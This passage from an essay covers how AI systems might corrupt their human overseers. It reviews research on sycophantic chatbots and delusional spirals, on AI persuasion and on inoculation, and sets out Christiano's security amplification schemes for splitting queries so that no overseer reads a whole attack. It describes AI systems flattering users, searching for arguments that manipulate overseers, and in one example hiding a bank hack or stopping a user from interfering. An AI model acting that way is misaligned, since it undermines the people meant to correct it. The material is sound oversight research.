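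The timing of the rating also matters. Companies usually ask people to judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to looking back from the end. Under this objective, converting Bob is the better choice even if there is only one step, because it earns 100 instead of 10. Hugh's rating would have the same weakness if he spent his hours of deliberation reading material that Arthur had supplied.

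### Agreement that feeds on itself

Some people have become confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots that kept agreeing with them. Researchers call this delusional spiralling. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. By its criteria, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient.

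These participants came forward because of harm, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common such spirals are or whether the chatbots caused them. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user could spiral into delusion. In the paper's model, the user starts out 50% sure of a claim that is true. In each round she states an opinion for or against it, with the probability of each matching her current confidence. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and passes one on. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever piece better supports the opinion she has just stated, whichever side that is.

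Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood only after hearing twelve more misleading pieces than accurate ones, which happens less than 1% of the time with an impartial chatbot.

Now suppose the chatbot reports only true facts but always chooses the one she would prefer. When she states the false opinion, it can find a fact to support her 64% of the time, because only 36% of the time do both pieces point towards the truth. When she states the true opinion, she hears a misleading fact only 16% of the time. If she is confident of the falsehood to degree q, the chance that the next message misleads her is

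0.64q + 0.16(1 − q),

which is more than half once q passes about 0.71. If she believes that the chatbot is impartial, its messages will from then on tend to push her further into the mistake. Three misleading messages at the start are enough to take her past this point.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of chatbot sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent evidence and always did so to please the user, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of a falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to facts lowered the rate, but even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten led more users to this false certainty than an impartial one did.

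These users reasoned perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot was impartial. Users who knew it might be sycophantic, and kept estimating how much, did much better. They quickly noticed extreme sycophancy, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled them slightly more often than an impartial one did. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot stated only true facts.

If an informed user starts at even odds and correctly understands how likely each kind of source is and how it behaves, probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over those sources. She is therefore fairly safe on any one question. The greater danger for an overseer is that she misjudges how an AI selects what it tells her.

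The model concerns a factual claim, for which true evidence exists and can correct a person's mistaken belief. Some questions of value may have no such evidence. The nearest case in the simulations is the chatbot that always invents its evidence, whose users become confident of whichever opinion they happened to state first. If Dai is right that people's first answers in very unfamiliar situations are close to random, an agreeable AI could turn those answers into firm convictions.

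### How often it happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for any that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own or act against their own values. The study measured the potential for these harms and did not follow users to see whether the harms occurred. The potential was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

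*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. At the rate for value judgements, an overseer who had 20 conversations a day, 250 days a year, would have two or three such conversations a year. The true figure could be lower, because the rates were much higher in personal matters such as relationships, or higher, because overseeing an AI consists largely of making value judgements.

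If an AI is trained towards approval, the ratings are more worrying than these rates, because users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential for this kind of harm. The Decoder reports that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured a disempowering reply over a better alternative. Training towards approval could therefore make such replies more common. Sharma and colleagues found that they became more common over time, though that could also reflect changes in what people use chatbots for.

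### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best direct test of slow influence is more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

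If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would match the effect of the open conversation in about 20 months. But it might stop growing, because influence can fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If covert influence kept fading at that rate, new influence would soon only replace what had worn off, and the total would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations. Eight weeks is too short to tell which would happen.

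Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments with such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them in the real world. An overseer's job, however, includes listening to the AI's case for its proposals, so she could have an openly persuasive conversation every day. The covert chatbot also had an opportunity to persuade only when its subject came up, whereas an overseer's standards are relevant to every decision she makes.

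The overseer would also be listening to an unusually good persuader. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. But the study mostly measured opinions about policy, and a 21-point shift on an economic question is weak evidence of how far someone's basic values would move.

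An overseer might also come to doubt her values. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that they could increase it. This seems to conflict with the delusional spirals, in which people grew more certain. But those people were a small group who came forward because of harm, and many had exchanged thousands of messages, so both findings could be right. An overseer affected in the more ordinary way, by losing confidence, would keep her values but defend them less firmly when a proposal conflicted with them.

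### Noticing from the inside

An overseer who suspects that a year of this work has changed her values can ask whether her present standards seem right, but she has only those standards to judge by. Looking back over the year may not help either, since each small step may have seemed reasonable by the standards she held at the time.

A harmful change may also feel like learning. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. An overseer's feeling that her AI has informed her well is therefore little evidence that it has. Later corrections reversed the effect on participants' beliefs,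 but someone else had to provide them.

Correctly suspecting flattery may not be enough to protect a person from it. Chandra and colleagues cite two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during their spirals that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. Other research they review found that some people who notice flattery become more sceptical, while others accept it or even like it.

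A written record would be more useful than introspection. The overseer could answer a set of hard cases in writing on her first day, answer them again a year later, and compare the two sets of answers. This might reveal a change she had not noticed, but it would not show whether she had become wiser or been corrupted. To find out, she would need to know what caused the change, and if it came from thousands of small exchanges, there may be no particular one to examine. Comparing her answers with those of other overseers would help only if they had not spent the year working with the same AI.

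## Vigilance, training and refusal as protections

A written record may reveal that an overseer's values have changed only after the harm is done, so she would do better to reject a bad argument when she first encounters it. People have some natural ability to do this, and they can train it or decide in advance what they will not be talked into. They have mostly used these protections against other people, so past results may be a poor guide to how well the protections would work against an AI.

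### Can reasoning sound the alarm?

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected that explicit reasoning should let people notice a strange input. He agreed that people's quick value judgements would be horribly wrong in almost any surroundings but today's, but it wasn't obvious to him that their explicit reasoning would be too.

Dai replied that persuasive but wrong arguments are probably adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. Shah agreed on balance but found the case less clear than the one about images, because human reasoning has coped so well with new surroundings.

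That record is good evidence about distributional shift but much weaker evidence about adversarial inputs. When people moved into cities, nobody was searching for the arguments most likely to fool them. People also had ways to discover errors in their reasoning, because a badly designed bridge falls down and other mathematicians can check a proof. An overseer who reasons badly about the moral claims of future people may get no such correction.

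Dai found it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it might converge only for the few people who are especially good at it, and he expected it to be wrong very often in the short and even medium run. The short run includes the few hours an overseer might have for each decision.

The alarm depends on intuition and reasoning disagreeing. Suppose a proposal would give the overseer's own department more influence. She likes the idea at once, then finds respectable reasons for it, and never feels confused. Or suppose the proposal makes her uneasy, but the argument is so tight that she dismisses the feeling. Dai had warned of both failures, and added that even when the two do disagree, it isn't clear what someone who is confused about her own values can safely do.

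He wondered whether anyone in machine learning had tried making very different systems check each other. Shah knew that some older methods, which classify a picture roughly by how closely it resembles stored examples, tend to be more robust than deep networks, but he didn't know whether anyone had combined the two.

Dai's remaining doubt was about stronger optimisation, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose intuition catches 90% of bad arguments and reasoning independently catches 90% of the rest, so that 1% get past both. These checks are excellent against a swindler with ten stories, who has about a 10% chance that at least one works. But they are nearly useless against a search through 1,000 bad arguments, which will find about ten that work and will keep them if it selects for whatever persuades people.

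### Gut feeling or reflection

The history of American eugenics gives some support to the participant who trusted instinct over reflection. A law student who had researched it reported that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for forced sterilisation. The Supreme Court upheld a forced sterilisation law in 1927 by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, and the student couldn't tell whether his Catholicism, his bad temper or something else had led him to the right answer.

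Dai admitted that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better. Gut feelings have a poor record too, since many people once found interracial marriage disgusting, and argument helped change that.

The two sides may be thinking of different cases. When an argument recommends something familiar and terrible, such as killing a class of people, a feeling of horror reflects a great deal of human experience and deserves more trust than the argument. But people have almost no experience to inform that feeling when the question is whether to switch off a computer game full of sentient creatures. An overseer of advanced AI will probably face more unfamiliar cases than most people do.

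### Are people hard to mislead?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a broader case for optimism in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people would have stopped communicating if believing what they heard usually harmed them, so listeners must have ways of rejecting most harmful messages. He calls these "open vigilance". A listener compares a claim with what she already believes and weighs the arguments for it. She also considers whether the speaker is likely to know, wishes her well and will be held responsible for mistakes. Mercier's paper *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) contrasts this with the view, common in several fields, that people naturally conform and follow prestigious leaders.

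Much of Mercier's evidence comes from failed attempts at mass persuasion. Medieval peasants drove priests to despair by ignoring Christian teaching, Nazi propaganda failed to make Germans like the Nazis, and flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on presidential elections. He thinks people more often err by rejecting something true, such as the value of a vaccine, than by accepting something false.

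Vigilance doesn't require general suspicion. Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging whom to trust. Harkness's explanation is that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes finding that their trust was misplaced. An overseer could learn this way whether to trust an AI's reports on drug stocks, because somebody can count the drugs, but she may never find out that a moral argument misled her.

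A critical *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that people aren't gullible but disputes that deception is rare or usually fails. People readily believe things that fit their existing views and plans, and they defer to signs of status. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who pretended to be a doctor, partly because it is awkward to accuse a seemingly respectable man of fraud. The review also doubts that the failures of mass propaganda reveal much about people's evolved abilities to persuade and deceive. This matters for an overseer because her AI talks to her individually and knows what she already believes.

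Mercier also concedes that open vigilance makes mistakes in environments unlike the one it evolved in, such as those where people must judge claims about distant events or whole economies. This is the same problem as in Dai's argument from distributional shift, applied to trust.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study with debaters and canvassers, is harder to reconcile with Mercier's optimism. In it, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Vigilance is meant to stop false arguments, and here it apparently did little of that, though Mercier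 could reply that it is also meant to let informative ones through.

### Inoculation and how long it lasts

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion, much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease, by practising answers to a weakened version of a misleading argument before they meet the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to harmful influence by AI. It cites a meta-analysis in which the resistance extended to arguments that the training had not covered. This matters for overseers because their trainers can't know in advance what an AI will say.

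The protection fades, however. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change. Those given no preparation lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%, while those who had first read an inoculating message raised theirs from 85% to 92%.

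The benefit was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, when the statistical evidence for any effect was fairly weak. People who read the message again after about a week still had a benefit of 0.48 at 29 days. Short videos also worked for up to a month. A game in which players invent their own misinformation had an initial effect of 0.78, but it was no longer statistically significant nine days later.

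How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered, and less on how motivated they were to defend themselves. An overseer would therefore need regular practice. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of such a game wore off within two months, but lasted for three when participants took repeated tests.

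Researchers have also disputed whether inoculation makes people better judges or only more suspicious. Suppose an overseer believes 80% of true reports and 40% of false ones, and after training believes 60% and 20%. On the standard statistical model of such judgements, her ability to tell true from false hasn't changed, and she falls for half as many false reports only because she now demands more before believing any report.

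Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that the games had broadly made players more sceptical of all news, without making them better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached the same conclusion from new data, in which players believed fewer false posts but also fewer true ones.

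*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2026) then pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis, which used far fewer studies. The larger dataset probably deserves more weight, though it doesn't show that every game works. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, report that players are better at distinguishing misinformation from reliable information when they also do exercises with feedback. However, such exercises require somebody who knows the right answers.

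Most of this training concerns news, and much of it teaches people to recognise tricks such as emotional language and false choices. AI seems to persuade people mainly by supplying many factual claims, so an overseer who had learned to spot these tricks could still miss most of what was persuading her.

A plain warning may be more useful there. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that developers or users can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that it may present one side selectively. The notice reduced attitude change by about 48%. Telling people which conclusion the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

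Halving the effect with a single paragraph is impressive. But the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether people became more discerning or just harder to persuade. An experienced overseer may also gain less from the reminder because they already know that an AI can argue for a side.

### Refusing to be argued into action

An overseer could instead adopt a fixed policy of not acting on certain arguments, even when she can't refute them. The blogger Scott Alexander defends something close to this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay from 2013 that he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and thought he was obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He finally stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing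 as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that his own sense of conviction about ancient history was worthless, and decided to believe the professors.

In the notation used earlier, P(C | T) and P(C | not T) were equal for Alexander, so being convinced of a claim did not change the odds that it was true. He therefore calls ignoring such arguments the correct Bayesian response. He thinks even very clever people do this. For example, he has never heard a coherent argument against the simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

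A policy of rejecting weird claims also leads people to reject sound arguments. In circles where it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, someone who follows the policy will go on believing in astrology. Alexander thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. An overseer with this policy might dismiss a correct warning that her accepted practices were harming someone.

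How much this cost matters depends on the decision. Suppose approving a bad action does L units of harm, and refusing a good one loses G units of benefit. She should approve only if the probability that the argument is right exceeds

L / (L + G).

If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the very skilful persuader in the earlier example, whose success made a conclusion about 51% likely, would just meet it. If a wrong approval would do 20 times as much harm, the overseer needs to be about 95% sure, which is more than that persuader can make her. Refusal is therefore a sensible rule for drastic, irreversible actions, but it is wasteful for small experiments.

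The rule also needs a safe default. Alexander could fall back on the professors, but in Dai's computer game neither switching the creatures off nor leaving them running is clearly safe. The rule also gives little protection against gradual change, because no single step has to sound weird. A very strict version would leave a thoughtful overseer as closed to correction as the people with simple values whom Dai described.

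### Waiting before acting

Alexander admires responsible doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until a long cycle of further studies and reviews has confirmed them. An overseer could adopt part of this practice by waiting before acting on an argument.

Some evidence suggests that waiting would help. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Waiting a month would probably not be enough, because more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the earlier experiments.

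But people also forget good arguments. The doctors' delay is useful because other people run trials in the meantime. An overseer who only waits may drift back to her old opinion, whether or not it was right. She would gain more if somebody looked for rebuttals during those months. She would also have to stay away from the AI that made the case, because weekly conversations could keep renewing its influence.

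Nobody can wait several months before each of a thousand routine approvals. A waiting period is more realistic for changes to the overseer's general standards, which are few and affect many later decisions.

### Committees and trained gatekeepers

Whether a committee is safer than one person depends on how persuasive the argument is. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 30% chance of accepting a bad argument. A majority will accept it only about 10% of the time. But if somebody searches for and finds an argument that persuades 60% of people, a majority will accept it about 73% of the time, and a single overseer would be safer.

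Requiring a unanimous vote reduces that 73% to about 1%. But if each member accepts a sound argument 90% of the time, the committee will also reject about 61% of sound arguments. Real members aren't independent either, because they hear the same briefings and talk to one another, and copies of one overseer would share all her weaknesses. The justices who upheld forced sterilisation included both progressives and conservatives, yet eight of the nine accepted the case for it. A unanimity rule would have stopped them because the ninth justice dissented, though he never explained why.

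Shah hoped to go further and train AI supervisors so that they no longer had human safety problems, because this would make the technical work much easier. He imagined each AI having its own highly trained supervisors. The AI would learn their ways of thinking and then consider whether people were ready for a new technology before handing it over. The supervisors would not necessarily turn down dangerous requests themselves.

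Dai asked how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation. Shah answered that good habits of reasoning would help somewhat, but that he had mostly not been thinking about such cases. His proposal is therefore more promising for honest mistakes in unfamiliar situations than for attacks.

Dai also pointed out that the supervisors could protect the world only if they stopped anyone without the same training from running an AI. He called such a group a cabal and thought that giving people such power carried a high risk of corrupting them. He also thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented this. Shah said the supervisors would probably have to act that way, though he hadn't thought about it much. He agreed that the risk seemed potentially serious but wasn't sure that it ruled the idea out.

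Neither offered evidence about how large the risk is. Existing institutions limit it by giving officials short terms and letting courts or voters overrule them, and supervisors could work under similar rules. But these rules depend on outsiders strong enough to enforce them, and a body that controls everyone's access to advanced AI may leave few such outsiders. Letting an outside group remove the supervisors would restore some of this outside control, but a persuasive AI could then try to talk that group into removing the most careful supervisors.

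## Restricting what each overseer sees

Christiano proposed preventing any overseer from seeing enough of an argument for it to work. A large group would split each problem into small pieces, and each member would handle one piece without looking at the rest. He called the aim security amplification, meaning that the combined group should be harder to attack than any of its members. This protection is more drastic than warnings, waiting periods and committees, which let the overseer take in the whole argument and then try to improve her response to it.

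An attack, in his sense, is a series of messages that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a threat or a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. He assumed that everybody communicates by text.

### Ten copies and one argument

Christiano imagined a group of copies of himself, each of which feels an irresistible urge to do harm on one random day in a million. When one copy feels the urge, the others are almost certainly having a normal day and can outvote him. Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining people so that chance failures like this become rarer, perhaps one day in a billion.

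A group that divides up its work needs a way to tolerate individual failures, because more people means more chances to fail. If ten people each fail 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result, the group will fail about 10% of the time. Christiano suggested having three copies of an agent discuss each decision, each propose an action, and vote on the proposals. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the probability that at least two fail is about 3ε², which is three in a trillion when ε is one in a million.

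A single failure among the three is much more likely, at about 3ε. If the two sound copies chose among the proposals at random, they would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be ε again. The vote therefore helps only if sound copies can recognise a bad proposal better than chance. Christiano thought they probably could, unless the bad copy was much cleverer than they were.

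Voting among ten copies of the same person doesn't protect against an attack, because an argument that would persuade one copy to sabotage the group would also persuade the other nine if they read it. Adding more copies can't fix this, so Christiano tried to change what each copy reads.

### Passing on what nobody has read

In his scheme, meta-execution, a message can contain pointers as well as text. A pointer works like a labelled envelope. Someone who receives the question "When did [a] happen?" can open [a], or hand it unopened to a fresh copy along with a question about it.

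Take the question "Was the American tariff of 1930 a cause of the Great Depression?" The person at the top might see only "Was [a] a cause of [b]?" and send out four smaller questions:

- When did [a] happen?
- When did [b] begin?
- Is [the first date] earlier than [the second date]?
- Could [a] have made [b] worse once it had begun?

The answers to the first three are June 1930, 1929 and no. Other people split the last question further, into what [a] changed and whether [b] depended on it. The person at the top might conclude that the tariff didn't start the Depression but may have deepened it. If [a] had turned out to be a long, manipulative essay about tariffs, no one person would have read all of it, because one person would have asked others about its sentences, and they would have asked others about the words.

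The example also shows how the group can miss a relevant consideration. Investors can react to a law before it passes, so the order of the dates doesn't settle the matter. A historian who saw the whole question might think of this immediately, but the group will consider it only if somebody knows to ask whether people expected [a].

Christiano also considered a phrase that makes the overseer fail whenever she sees it or even thinks of it. If each word of the input goes to a different copy of the overseer, no copy reads the whole phrase. A copy might still produce the phrase by accident while writing a message, but an attacker can't rely on that if the copies vary their wording at random. This would turn the attack into a chance failure, which reliability amplification may be able to handle.

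### How complex a question is

To argue that small pieces are safer, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined picking queries at random by any method he might use without meaning harm. Sometimes he would type random characters, and sometimes he would ask about an event in his life. Half of the time, he would pick a random query, imagine the group answering it, and take one of the smaller queries that came up along the way. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

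k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, as selection pressure is. A query that turns up once in about a million draws has a complexity of 20 bits.

Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of the pieces that nobody can split further. Christiano hoped that k₀ is less than kₐ. If so, the group can break any query of complexity kₐ or more into pieces simpler than kₐ, none of which can be an attack. Any attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person.

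Groups can also be built out of groups. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has 60 bits, and each split makes queries at least 5 bits simpler. A group of people can then safely handle any query under 65 bits, because its members receive pieces under 60. A group made up of such groups can handle any query under 70. Ten rounds would add 50 bits, making an attack about 10¹⁵ times as hard to find. Security therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that every split does simplify the queries.

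### What a piece has to leave out

Splitting a query doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that answering a query always involves N subqueries, and that the subquery Q′ can come up while answering Q₁, Q₂ and various others. The random process picks a query and then one of its subqueries half of the time, so it reaches Q′ through Q₁ with probability μ(Q₁) / 2N. Adding up all the routes gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

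If M different queries lead to Q′, each as likely as the original query Q, this becomes μ(Q′) ≥ M × μ(Q) / 2N. In bits,

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − log₂ M + log₂ 2N.

The formula guarantees a simpler subquery only when M is greater than 2N. With N = 16 subqueries, 2N is 32 and log₂ 32 is 5, so each subquery must omit more than 5 bits of information about the original. Someone who saw only the subquery should therefore have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original.

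"When did [a] happen?", where [a] is the tariff, does well by this standard. People might ask it while answering any of 1,000 equally likely questions, such as whether the tariff was a consequence of the First World War. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, the subquery is at least 5 bits simpler than the question it came from, even if that question produces 16 subqueries. "Leaving banks aside, was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" does badly because hardly any other question leads to it, so it could deliver an attack to the next person almost intact.

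Christiano said there was no way this was the right definition of complexity, and he expected that people could find a better one. The proof that groups are safer therefore relies on a measure that its inventor doesn't accept, though the idea that a piece should reveal little about the whole doesn't depend on the exact definition.

### Testing every permitted input

The argument also works only if queries below some level of complexity are never attacks. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) would contain no attacks, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. The overseer he had in mind was a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues had briefed on every danger they could think of.

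These are intuitions, but people could test the lower figure. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces roughly 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano expected testers who made a little effort to find attacks to succeed ten to a thousand times as often as blind sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspected that the overseer could be strengthened against any attack they did find.

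However, random testing gives little protection against an attacker who searches. Suppose there are 10³⁰ permitted inputs, and testers try 100 million of them at random without finding an attack. They can be 95% confident that no more than about three inputs in 100 million are attacks, but there could still be about 3 × 10²² attacks in total. The attacker needs only one, and a guided search can find attacks that random testing misses, as it did with Gaziv's photographs.

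If there are only 100 million permitted inputs, testers can try every one. This would take one person 500 years, but 500 people could do it in a year. An attacker then gains nothing by searching harder, because no untested inputs remain. A limit on complexity can keep the set this small. If every permitted query must have a probability of at least one in 100 million, there can be at most 100 million of them, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The testers would have to work through a list, since 100 million random draws would miss more than a third of the rarest queries.

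This protection depends on the testers recognising a bad response. That should be easy if the overseer starts planning sabotage, but not if she makes a subtle moral mistake that the testers would make too.

### Ten words at a time

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. All three winning entries he announced in *Prize for probable problems* bear on this scheme. One of them, William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that readers were confusing two very different overseers.

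The overseer Saunders called high-bandwidth has between 15 minutes and a day for each task, reads as much of the material as she can, and asks copies of herself for help. The low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small, finite set, whether they are the original question or answers from other copies. Saunders worked out what this overseer could see under Christiano's two figures.

| | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
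|---|---|---|
| Christiano's intuition | Probably safe | Probably unsafe |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Years for one tester to check them all | 500 | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The question about the tariff has 12 words, slightly more than the lower figure allows. An overseer can see ten words only because typical English is so predictable. An overseer who had to be ready for any combination of words could see just two.

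Since the set is finite, people could also record what the overseer does with each input and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a large arrangement of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. A table has the advantage over a person that its values won't gradually change over a year of work, but it also won't learn anything.

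The high-bandwidth version is easier to believe in because its overseers think like ordinary people, and Saunders thought some version of it could be implemented immediately. But as more copies work on a problem, it becomes more likely that one will be corrupted, and that copy can pass the attack on to the others. Saunders warned that people who found the high-bandwidth version plausible might count Christiano's optimism as further support, even though Christiano was mostly optimistic about the low-bandwidth version. After distinguishing the two, Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work, but still saw the high-bandwidth version as a possible stopgap for limited tasks over a limited time.

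### Skills that need the whole input

Dai had suggested translation as a skill that people can't break into parts. A fluent translator knows much more about both languages than she can explain, and she can use that knowledge only by reading the sentence. Christiano accepted that his scheme would lose such skills. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary. He described the result as an impoverished overseer who can answer only the billion most common queries.

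In the discussion of his prize-winning post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked Christiano to show how the system would find the meaning of a sentence about "some of the undisciplined children in his class" who couldn't sit still. Dai chose the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were so restless, or that the undisciplined children tended to be like this.

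Christiano's method was to split the sentence in two at every possible place, ask for the likely meanings of each half, and then ask which pairs of meanings make sense together. The sentence has 20 words, so there are nearly 1.8 billion ways to keep splitting it down to single words, though many of these share the same phrases. The method finds the literal meaning fairly easily. Christiano wasn't sure it would find the other meaning unless the group also searched a large database of similar sentences or went through nearby meanings one by one.

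Dai's main worry was that being helpful might resemble translation. A good assistant comes to understand the person she works for, uses that understanding to interpret vague requests, and weighs what the person asked for against what they would want, while leaving them in control. People do most of this without knowing how. An overseer who sees ten words at a time would probably take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. For example, a system with such overseers could respond to a request to make money by hacking into a bank, because it fails to account for the user's likely objection.

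Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which he thought a system could probably learn to avoid. He was trying to prevent a different kind of failure, such as a system that hides the hacking because it knows you would stop it. People can still correct a system that is honest but clumsy. The distinction seems reasonable, but it means the scheme protects people much less from an AI that misunderstands them than from one that works against them.

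Christiano hoped that a large enough group could recover the lost skills by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai thought the same problem would arise with the experts. An attack could corrupt them if the system showed them large pieces, and they couldn't use what they know if it showed them only small ones. He also asked why anyone would use people as "human transistors" when a computer could follow the same rules. Christiano answered that even on small inputs, people can do more than hand-written rules. More importantly, he said, training an AI to imitate the group could turn a hopelessly slow procedure into a competitive one.

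### When every member behaves well

A group can go wrong even if none of its members does. In one of Christiano's examples, someone is asked what to do for a user and splits the question into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent. But the answer to the first only approximates the user's values, and answering the second means searching for the behavior that scores highest on that description, even where the description is wrong. A system working this way would also have a reason to stop the user from interfering.

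Christiano preferred to ask what to do given the group's best guess about the user's values. A guess can be checked, so this question leaves room for asking the user. Whoever splits up the task has to understand the difference this wording makes, and Christiano didn't think good sense was enough. He expected success to depend mainly on progress in the theory of what makes a system resist correction.

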